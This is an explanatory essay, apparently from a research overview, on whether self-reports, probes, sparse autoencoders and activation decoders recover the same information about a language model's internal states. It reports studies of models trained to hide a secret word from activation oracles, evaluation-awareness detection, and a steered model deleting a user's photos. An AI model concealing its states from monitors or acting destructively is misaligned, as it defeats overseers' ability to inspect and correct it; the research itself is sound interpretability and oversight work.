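# Do self-reports, probes and decoders reveal the same information about a language model's internal states?

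## Internal states, and the methods that put them into words

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes many intermediate numbers between receiving text and producing more. These numbers can carry information that the output may not reveal, such as the user's likely native language, a candidate rhyme for the end of the next line, or signs that a conversation is a test. The model's internal state is the values of these numbers at a given moment. The term does not imply that the model has experiences or awareness.

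An investigator can put a model's internal states into words by asking the model about itself, fitting a simple classifier to its activations, or training a second language model to translate the activations into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company used such a translator when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) notes that welfare assessments and oversight increasingly rely on models' self-reports. If the methods all recover the same information, one that takes less work can replace one that takes more, and any of them can check the others. Otherwise, a disagreement between two methods may mean that one is wrong, or only that they draw on different information.

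### From text to activations

Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (about ten of them here), and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, so that the list at "is" can pick up something from the list at "Dallas". It also has a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to what is already there:

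activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + MLP output

An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, which completes it with "Austin". Partway through the model's computation, they found activity that represented Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced that activity with the pattern for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This case is unusually clean, though even here the Texas step ran alongside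 some shortcut reasoning. The tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

What a method finds depends a good deal on which token and which layer it reads. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues had the same model write the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The activation at the line break already carried candidate rhymes such as "rabbit", and interfering with them changed the final word only when the researchers did it at that token. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a reading technique that works best between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. The technique picks up noise in earlier layers and little beyond the coming output in later ones.

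Nobody can read these numbers directly, partly because there are so many. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small by current standards but typical of experiments in this field, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, so a ten-token prompt yields about 1.3 million numbers. The harder problem is that a single number usually means nothing by itself. Barez and colleagues point out that one could rotate the coordinate axes of the running total and preserve the computation. Individual units (neurons) inside the MLPs are more natural to inspect, but many of them respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions and so has to store them as overlapping directions. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since such neurons can also arise in other ways. Either way, researchers mostly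 search for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers in an activation.

### Self-reports, probes, sparse autoencoders and decoders

The target model is the model whose internal states an investigator is studying. A self-report is the target model's answer, in ordinary text, to a question about its state or behaviour. Anyone who can chat with the model can collect one, without access to its activations.

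A linear probe is a direction, or a simple classifier, that researchers fit to activations to detect one property chosen beforehand, such as whether a statement is true. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Researchers often evaluate these scores with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

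A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, splits an activation into a few active features from a very large set. Researchers don't have to choose the features in advance, but they do have to label them afterwards, usually by examining the passages that activate each one most strongly.

A decoder is a language model that turns another model's activations into text. One kind, the activation oracle (AO), takes an activation in its prompt, along with a question such as "Is the sentiment positive?", and answers it. Another kind, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses two models and no question. One model describes the activation in a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

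### Recoverable, used and stated

Suppose a probe separates test scenarios from ordinary conversations with an AUROC of 0.99. This result would support the claim that whether a conversation is a test can be recovered from the activation, but it would not establish that the model knows when it is being tested. Whether the model uses this property, in the sense that its output depends on it, is a separate question. So is whether a method's output states the property when an investigator applies the method.

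Barez and colleagues give the standard reasons why recovering a property from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. The probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property, and later layers may never use the information. To test for use, researchers have to intervene. They can remove the property from the activations and see whether the output changes, or steer the model by adding a chosen vector to the activations and see how its outputs or reports change. If nothing changes, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property, because it may hold the same information elsewhere.

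Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how far the features that a probe reads also affect a model's answers. They used a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and gave the model factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively. Using an SAE, they ranked features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to it. The top 100 features on the two lists had only 12 in common, though that is far more than chance would produce. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe favoured flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they repeated the test on five resamplings of the data, the gap narrowed to about 10.5%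 for shared features against 5.9% for probe-only features, though the order held each time. So some of what this probe read did affect the answer, but no one could have identified which part from a high probe score.

Ferrara's experiment separates all three claims. Earlier researchers had found a direction in several open models that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of states such as sadness and fear. Ferrara added this direction to the activations of three such models during neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed.

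- A linear probe, applied at the point where the report begins, told pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy.
- The direction also altered conduct. Offered a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, against 16% to 29% under the sadness direction.
- Yet that model named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials.

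The models failed to report the injected state even though they had the information to do so. After a little extra training on the task, the two smaller models reported it correctly on every held-out example. Injected states are artificial, though, and a model might report a naturally arising state more readily.

Decoders can also fail to report information that probes can find. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide a secret word. In the clearest setting, an oracle trained on the ordinary model named the word 94% of the time. An oracle trained on a model that was hiding that same word named it 35% of the time, although probes could still find the word inside the oracle itself.

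Probes do not always reveal more than self-reports do. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning raised a model's compliance with a set of ingredient bans from 4% to 90%, while its score for listing those bans on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. But a probe for whether the model would avoid a given ingredient beat base rates by only 6.4 percentage points, and the model's verbal answers were more accurate than the probe.

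The opposite mismatch is a confabulation, a plausible statement from a model or a decoder that nothing in the state it describes supports. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. Confabulations lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what the target model represents or what drives its behaviour. An explanation can match what the model represents without matching what drives its behaviour.

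### What stands in for ground truth

The error about the Korean chronicle was easy to catch because readers could compare it with the passage. For most claims about internal states, there is no such text to compare with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they lack ground truth for what an activation encodes in general, and that a model's belief about whether it is being tested cannot be observed. A human label on a prompt can't supply that ground truth, because it describes the prompt rather than how the model interpreted it. Researchers therefore use substitutes for ground truth.

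The simplest tests use a known input. If the instructions tell a model to talk like a pirate, its activations should reflect that, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train the decoders in *Activation Oracles* partly on questions about such instructions. But anyone who can read or guess the instructions can also answer these questions without seeing the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that an ordinary language model given the full input would probably do well on all of their tests of this kind.

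Researchers can get around this by training a model, called a model organism, to have a hidden property that they know but the prompt does not reveal. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Researchers know the correct answer in such tests, but the model's internal state may be unrepresentative. Narrow training can leave traces that are unusually easy to read, which is why 90% of the Gemma models' training data was general chat.

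Later behaviour is a third substitute. An investigator obtains a prediction about what the model will do, then runs the model and checks whether the prediction was right. This works for any model without special training, but it tests only the prediction, not the account of the state behind it, so a good guess based on how models usually behave scores as well as a real reading of the state.

Interventions come closest to testing whether a description is accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, where the NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. However, the steering worked only about half the time, and even a success shows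 only that something in the description bears on the output, not that every claim in it is true.

### An older question in a new form

Psychologists studied a version of this problem before language models existed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the target words (here "Tide"), from 10% to 20%. The students could recall the pairs but almost never cited them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide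 was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a choice often apply a theory about what would plausibly cause it, rather than consulting any memory of the process. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but they report that this largely failed to bias the studies, because their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than people's reports. Other psychologists disputed the breadth of the claim over the following decade. The point that applies best to language models is that a report can be accurate without any inner access. If a person's theory happens to fit the case, their report will be correct, but an outsider with the same theory could have given it. A language model has learned from an enormous number of human explanations, so it has many plausible theories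 to draw on, and so does a decoder, which is itself a language model.

The worry became pressing as the methods multiplied. Patchscopes and LatentQA appeared in 2024. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt and has a copy of the model put it into words without further training, while LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations. Activation oracles followed in December 2025 and NLAs in May 2026. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026) describes such decoders as a growing family. In June 2026, Bai wrote in *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* that it was unclear "whether different methods are even verbalizing the same thing". In August 2026, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* tested this on Qwen3.6-27B by giving several readouts exactly the same activation and comparing the concepts they produced.

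## How each method produces its answer

Two methods can read the same activation but produce different kinds of information about it. An activation oracle gives the kind of answer its training data contained, while a natural language autoencoder writes whatever text helps its second half rebuild the activation. We can learn little from comparing their outputs unless we know what each method takes as input and what its training rewarded.

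Suppose a model has read "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and a line break, and is about to write the second line. Let h be its middle-layer activation at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" there, so there is something to report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a real NLA explanation of h from Claude Opus 4.6. The other example outputs for this couplet are hypothetical and only show the form of an answer.

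### Self-reports

To get a self-report without accessing h directly, an investigator adds a question to the conversation, such as "Which word were you planning to end the next line with?", and the model continues the text. The model computes new activations for every token of the question and the answer, and its attention layers can bring in information from the line break. They can just as easily bring in the words "carrot" and "grab it", from which anyone might guess "rabbit". The model could answer "I was going to end on 'rabbit'" using either source, and the wording would be the same.

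The question is also asked after the model has finished writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this gives the model a chance to combine cues it hadn't combined while writing. The method also depends on the model answering honestly.

Researchers can train a model to report on itself if they have correct answers to train it on. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) took these answers from the model's behaviour. They gave the model a prompt such as "Early in 1931, the", recorded its completion ("Kingdom of Nejd") and extracted a simple property, in this case the second character, "i". In a separate conversation, they asked the model what the second character of its output would be if it received that prompt. The training example paired this question with the answer "i". Other properties included whether a number would be even and whether a choice would be the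 more wealth-seeking one.

Binder and colleagues asked for properties of the output because a model could answer "What would your output be?" by ignoring the question and responding to the prompt inside it. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested it on six others, using the same kinds of property. The models had to answer without first reasoning in writing. Before fine-tuning, they did about as well as if they had always given the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a trained model might run the hypothetical prompt internally and then work out the property of the result, but they did not investigate the mechanism.

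This kind of label can have little to do with what an investigator wants to know. If the model finishes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", the correct second character is again "i". A model could learn to give that answer without using any information about the rabbit.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their answers from inside the model instead. They ran an established interpretability procedure on a target model, wrote the result as text, and trained an "explainer" model to produce that text when asked. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual one for language models. It is low when the explainer gives the correct text a high probability:

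loss = −average of log p(E | q)

Here q is the question and E is the procedure's answer. They used three kinds of question:

- **Feature descriptions.** Which inputs activate a given direction? If the direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
- **Activation patching.** The researchers run the target model on "Paris is the capital of", but swap in activations from "Rome is the capital of" at one token. The explainer has to predict whether the output changes, and to what.
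- **Input ablation.** They delete part of the input, such as "Hint: B" in a multiple-choice question. The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes, and to what.

Only input ablation involves a self-report in the ordinary sense, with text going in and text coming out. For the other two, Li and colleagues insert a vector from the target model into the explainer's input, so the explainer works as a decoder. They leave the target model unchanged and train either a copy of it or a different model as the explainer. They acknowledge that even the copy explains "itself" only in a loose sense.

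Unlike ordinary self-reports, these trained reports can be checked against labels. But if the labelling procedure describes a feature badly, the explainer learns to describe it badly too.

### Linear probes

A probe works on h directly. Researchers pick a property, say whether the next line will mention an animal, and collect activations from many prompts for which they know the answer. The probe has one weight for each number in the activation, plus an offset b:

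score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

There are two common ways to find the weights. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The alternative needs no optimisation. Researchers average the activations that have the property, average those that don't, and subtract:

w = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

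Difference of means and logistic regression can produce different directions from the same data. The difference of means depends only on the two class averages. Logistic regression also depends on how the activations scatter around those averages, so it can give a lot of weight to a direction in which the classes differ slightly but very consistently. This can make it more accurate, but it can also make it fit a pattern that is accidental to the dataset.

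A linear probe with 4,096 weights and an offset can perfectly separate almost any 4,097 activations, even if coin tosses decide the labels. Because a perfect fit can be accidental, researchers usually penalise large weights and test the probe on examples they didn't use to fit it.

The animal probe might give h a score of 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.91. The probe outputs only this score, so it doesn't identify the animal. To test for a rabbit, researchers would have to think of that possibility and fit another probe.

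A more flexible kind of probe takes statements as part of its input, so a single probe can cover many objects and states. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used one as a baseline for their own method. They generated 12,900 descriptions of small text-adventure worlds, each involving an object that was in one state and not in another. They turned a statement of each state into a vector, c₊ for the true one and c₋ for the false one, and fitted a matrix W so that c₊·Wh would exceed c₋·Wh. Training the probe took 9,500 labelled examples.

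Researchers can also use the subtraction method to make steering vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one for evaluation awareness by subtracting the activations for a matched control prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model was being tested. A direction that detects a property can therefore also be used to steer the model towards it, though directions that detect well do not always steer well.

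### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

A sparse autoencoder learns its own set of directions from unlabelled activations. In its standard form it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec

and its training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first line gives the strength of every feature, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the first part of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second part penalizes having many features active at once, and researchers choose λ to set the strength of the penalty. Some versions drop this penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. The SAEs that Li and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B have about 131,000 features per layer, or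 32 for every number in the activation.

At this point the features have only index numbers. Researchers once labelled features by hand, which is impractical for millions of them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source pipeline in which language models write and evaluate the labels. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small early language model, would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

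A language model writes the label by looking for what passages in which the feature was active have in common. One way to score the label is simulation, in which a second language model reads the label, without seeing the feature's activity, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token of some text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. Li and colleagues define the best description of a direction as the one with the highest correlation.

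For the couplet, the output might be "rabbits and hares (8.1), rhyming verse (6.4), end of a line of poetry (5.9), root vegetables (1.3)". Such a list doesn't show how the items are related, for example whether the rabbit has already appeared in the text or is planned for the next line.

The labelling model never receives h. It labels each feature using other texts, often those in which the feature was strongest, and the label then applies wherever the feature is active, even weakly or in quite different contexts. An SAE readout can be wrong either because the features fail to capture part of h, which then gets no label, or because their labels are misleading.

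### Patching an activation into a prompt

The target model can also put h into words itself, without any extra training. SelfIE, Chen and colleagues' method, relies on chat models' ability to summarise a passage. The researcher writes a second prompt, such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message", and runs the same model on it, replacing the activation at the placeholder X with h. The model then generates text with h in place of the message.

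In experiments on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, Chen and colleagues repeated the placeholder five times and overwrote all five copies with h at an early layer, whichever layer h had come from. They also began the model's reply with a phrase promising to summarise the message. It isn't obvious that an early layer can use an activation from a later one. They hypothesise that the layers share a format because each one adds to the same running total.

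Activations from different layers seem to match only roughly. SelfIE is sensitive to the size of the inserted vector, so when Li and colleagues used it as a baseline, they tried five scales, from the original size to 50 times that, and kept the best result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a copy of the target model with no further training wrote nonsense when they replaced a token's embedding with a middle-layer activation.

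Even when the output makes sense, only part of it may come from h. Suppose the model writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may have represented only the mountain, and the rest may be a natural way to carry on a sentence about Everest. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate a relevancy score for each token of the output:

relevancy = P(token | prompt, earlier output, h) − P(token | prompt, earlier output)

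If the score is near zero, the model would have written that token anyway. This check is useful because it needs no ground truth, but it shows only that h made a word more likely, not that the word describes h accurately.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) developed the same idea at around the same time, as a general framework in which researchers design the receiving prompt to suit their question. To find out which word an activation represents, *Patchscopes* uses a receiving prompt with examples of repeated words, which encourages the model to repeat whatever the inserted activation represents. The framework also includes older methods such as the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to a middle-layer activation and lists the most likely tokens. The Jacobian lens is a more recent, related method.

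With a SelfIE prompt, h might come out as "The message is a funny rhyme about a rabbit", and with a word-repetition prompt as the single word "rabbit". There is no training, and so no reward, and the output depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

### LatentQA and activation oracles

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a decoder to answer questions about a model's activations. To get activations with known contents, they gave the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by a user's message. A language model that could see the instruction then wrote questions and answers about how the assistant would behave. They started the decoder as a copy of the target model, gave it activations from the conversation along with a question, and trained it with cross-entropy loss on the answer.

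Pan and colleagues' dataset contained 16,732 question-answer pairs. They took activations from layer 15 of the target model and inserted them at the decoder's first layer. In some examples, they withheld the activations of the instruction itself, so the decoder had to rely on the instruction's effects on the activations of later tokens.

Activation oracles follow the same scheme with much more varied data. Karvonen and colleagues write prompts in this form:

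Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

Each of the three separate question marks is a placeholder for one activation. After the oracle's second layer, they add the target model's activation v to the oracle's own activation a at the placeholder:

a′ = a + ‖a‖ · v/‖v‖

This rescales v to the same length as a, so the two contribute equally wherever v came from. The same oracle can therefore take activations from different layers, an SAE feature's direction, or the difference between two models' activations on the same text. Pan and colleagues had overwritten the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting at the later insertion point, the activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

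Karvonen and colleagues train the oracle by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each of the model's weight matrices W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. At the rank they use, 64, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16.8 million weights needs only about half a million trainable ones. Switching the addition off turns the oracle back into the target model, so a single copy in memory can both produce the activations and be trained to interpret them. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took about ten hours on one H100, a chip common in AI data centres.

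The training data comes to about a million examples of three types:

- **Context prediction (600,000).** The oracle receives one or more activations from a web page or a chat and has to produce the tokens just before or just after them.
- **Classification (336,000).** It answers yes-or-no questions built from seven existing datasets, on matters such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. Two-thirds of these examples supply only a single activation, because an oracle with the activations for a whole passage could often recover the text and classify that.
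- **Instructions (64,000).** These come from Pan and colleagues' data.

In all three types, the correct answer is a fact about the text or the instructions, used as a substitute for a fact about the activation. Even when the oracle has to predict what comes next, the label is the text that actually followed in the document, which may differ from what the target model expected. For a couplet in a web page, the oracle would have to produce the poet's second line.

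The loss also falls whenever the oracle answers correctly, regardless of how it reached the answer. If the question makes one answer likely, the oracle can learn to give that answer and make little use of the activation. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and they note that an oracle will often answer even when its confidence is low. An oracle reading h might answer "Rabbit" when asked "What will the next line end with?", but it would probably also name a place if asked where the poet grew up, even if h held no information about that.

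The recipe varies somewhat. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the same researchers overwrote the activation at the first layer, retrained all of the model's weights, read from a single middle layer, and used only preceding tokens for context prediction. A result for "activation oracles" may therefore depend on which version produced it.

Oracles are also slower than probes. Anthropic, whose researchers helped develop oracles, notes that answering one question takes more computation than producing the activation did, because the oracle has to run once for every token of its answer. A probe or an SAE adds almost no computation to running the target model.

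### Natural language autoencoders

An NLA doesn't need questions or known answers, because it can check its output against the original activation. Both halves are language models with the target model's architecture.

The verbalizer has a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector in four or five short pieces of text. A special token in the prompt marks the vector's place, and the researchers replace that token's embedding with a rescaled copy of h. The verbalizer then writes a description, z.

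The reconstructor never receives h. It reads z, again inside a fixed prompt, and consists only of the layers up to the one that h came from. A learned linear map, with an offset, turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction, AR(z). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both halves to minimise the expected squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

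The average runs over many activations and over the descriptions that the verbalizer samples for them. To make L easier to interpret, they convert it into the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean of all the activations, so the denominator is the error from guessing the mean every time. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.50 and the NLA reduces it to 0.15, its FVE is 0.70.

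Squared error weights each direction by how much activations vary along it. A description could therefore omit something important, such as a suspicion that the conversation is a test, and lose very little FVE if that suspicion barely changes the activation. So an FVE of 70% does not mean that the description covers 70% of what the model represents, nor does it mean that 70% of its statements are true.

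Training has two stages. The first is a warm start, which is needed because untrained copies of the target model produce nonsense when used as the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the most important features that a language model would use to predict what came next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce this list from the target model's activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

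At this stage, the verbalizer has learned to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's guesses, made after reading the passage, about what another model might be attending to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The effect on style, at least, is lasting, since the verbalizer still writes short paragraphs with topic headings, as Opus did, at the end of training.

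The second stage uses no summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and each description earns a higher reward the closer its reconstruction is to the original. Because the error can't pass back through a discrete choice of words, this stage uses reinforcement learning instead of ordinary gradient descent to make the better descriptions more likely. Suppose four descriptions of h lead to squared errors of 0.20, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.10. The average is 0.15, so training raises the probability of the last two and lowers that of the first two. A penalty also limits how far the verbalizer's writing can drift from a reference model's.

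The reconstructor has the simpler task of predicting the original activations from the same descriptions, which it learns by ordinary regression. The two halves improve together, and the finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so progress slows during training. For Gemma-3-27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Anthropic has released NLAs for that model and for Llama-3.3-70B.

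The reconstruction loss doesn't depend on whether people can read the descriptions or whether their claims are true. The verbalizer could therefore develop a code that only the reconstructor can use. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while FVE continued to rise. The verbalizer could also copy the input, which would make reconstruction easy. A limit of about 500 tokens per description prevents it from copying a long passage in full, though descriptions sometimes quote the passage word for word.

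The published explanation of h has five short paragraphs. The first identifies a humorous verse, probably about a rabbit, and suggests "Because he was a greedy rabbit" as an ending. The last describes the line break as setting up the punchline. Another quotes the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the prompt. The explanation presents the planned rhyme and this invented line in the same confident tone.

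This result required no question about rabbits, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider a strength. If an investigator asks an oracle whether the model represents the user as Russian, the question suggests an answer. A verbalizer gets no such cue, so they argue that its mention of Russian is stronger evidence. The drawback is that an investigator with a specific question may read several paragraphs of the verbalizer's output and find nothing about it.

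Chalnev independently developed almost the same design. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, a decoder describes activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B in up to 128 tokens, and an encoder rebuilds each activation from the text. The reward is the cosine similarity between the original and the reconstruction, which measures how closely their directions match. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so this reward differs little from the NLA reward.

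The warm start differs more. Chalnev's decoder first trained on about 50,000 examples of LatentQA questions and prediction of nearby tokens, with no summaries. Its descriptions are usually guesses at the surrounding text. For a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, it described Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev suspects that the second stage reinforces whatever tendency the first one creates, because it rewards descriptions that put the model in a similar state. The invented line about a white jacket suggests that NLAs have some of the same tendency, despite their different warm start.

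### Inputs, objectives and rewards compared

| Method | Input | Training data | Objective | Output | What training actually rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted self-report | Conversation and a question | No data specific to the task | None specific to the task | Free text | Nothing specific to accurate self-description |
| Self-report trained on behaviour | Question about a hypothetical prompt | 30,000 questions, with answers from the model's own outputs | Match the recorded property | A word, number or character | Predicting a property of its own output |
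| Explainer trained on computations | Question, with an inserted vector for two of the three tasks | Tens of thousands of results from interpretability procedures | Cross-entropy on the result | A short description or a predicted output | Agreeing with the procedure |
| Linear probe | h | Activations with labels for one property | Logistic loss, or a simple difference of means | One number | Separating the labelled examples |
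| SAE with written labels | h for the features, passages of text for the labels | Unlabelled activations, then passages that activate each feature | Squared error plus a sparsity penalty | A list of features with strengths and labels | Rebuilding h from few features; training does not reward the labels |
| SelfIE and Patchscopes | h and a prompt | None | None | Free text or a single word | Nothing |
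| LatentQA | Activations and a question | 16,732 question-answer pairs about instructions | Cross-entropy on the answer | An answer | Matching an answer based on the instruction |
| Activation oracle | One or more activations and a question | About 1 million examples of three types | Cross-entropy on the answer | An answer | Matching facts about the text, by whatever route |
| NLA | h | Summaries by another model, then unlabelled activations | Squared distance between h and its reconstruction | A few short paragraphs | Text from which the reconstructor can rebuild h |
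| Cycle-consistent oracle | h | About 50,000 warm-up examples, then unlabelled activations | Cosine similarity between h and its reconstruction | Up to 128 tokens of text | Text from which the encoder can rebuild h |

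## What "the same information" means and why a fair comparison is hard

Suppose an investigator asks a model whether the line it is about to write will end in an animal, and also puts that question to an activation oracle that reads h, the activation at the line break. Each gives the right answer for 80% of couplets. The two methods could still be "recovering the same information" in any of four senses, or only in the first:

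- **Equal accuracy.** Both methods are right equally often.
- **The same answers.** They give the same answer on each item.
- **The same errors.** They go wrong on the same items more often than two unrelated methods of that accuracy would.
- **The same internal cause.** Both answers depend on the same part of the target model's state, so changing that part changes both.

### Agreement and shared errors

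When two methods each get 80 of 100 yes/no items right, how often they agree depends on which items they miss. If both miss the same 20, they agree on all 100. If they miss entirely different items, they agree on 60. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image classifiers make the same mistakes as people. They used a measure called error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each answer is right or wrong:

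κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is 0.68 here, the agreement if errors were independent. If the two methods agree on 84 items, κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. They then share 12 of the 20 errors each makes, compared with 4 expected by chance.

| Errors in common (of 20) | Agreement | Error consistency (κ) | Accuracy when the two agree |
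|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 | 100% |
| 4 | 68% | 0 | 94% |
| 12 | 84% | 0.5 | 86% |
| 20 | 100% | 1 | 80% |

The last column matters when using one method to check another. If two methods agree more often at a given accuracy, they share more errors, so each agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If their errors are identical, the second method provides no check on the first.

Raw agreement is especially misleading when accuracy is high, since two independent methods that are each 98% accurate will agree on about 96% of items. Error consistency (κ) corrects for this, but *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) shows that it depends strongly on the accuracy gap between the two systems and on how readily each one gives a particular answer. If one method is 95% accurate and the other 60%, κ cannot exceed 0.15, even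 if the less accurate method gets wrong every item that the other does. It is safer to compare the underlying scores where they exist, such as a probe's output and the probability an oracle assigns to "yes". κ is also noisy in small samples. With 100 items and 80% accuracy, two independent methods will produce a κ anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.2.

Shared errors do not establish a shared cause. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that always produce the same output by different steps. Two methods might also share errors because a misleading word in the prompt affects both, or because the labels are wrong. For example, if a question is labeled as a benchmark question but the target model represented it as an ordinary request, two methods that correctly report that representation will both be scored as wrong.

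Geirhos and colleagues also hold that an error consistency of zero rules out a common strategy. That inference is weaker for methods that sample text at random, because two noisy methods can make independent errors even when they read the same state. Researchers therefore need to know how often each method gives the same answer when repeated. To establish a common cause, they have to intervene on the target's state.

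Bai offers three possible explanations for disagreement between methods. The methods may put different parts of the same computation into words, they may reflect different mechanisms behind the same behaviour, or some of their output may have little grounding in the computation. An agreement score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How much one activation can reveal

Information theory seems to offer a simple limit on what a decoder can report. The mutual information between two variables A and B, written I(A; B), is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. If a property Y is equally likely to be true or false, and h always determines which, then h carries one bit of information about Y.

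Let D be the answer of a decoder that reads only h. The question and the decoder's weights are the same for every item, so nothing but h can tell the decoder about this particular one. The target model, in turn, computed h from the text. Therefore:

I(Y; D) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; text)

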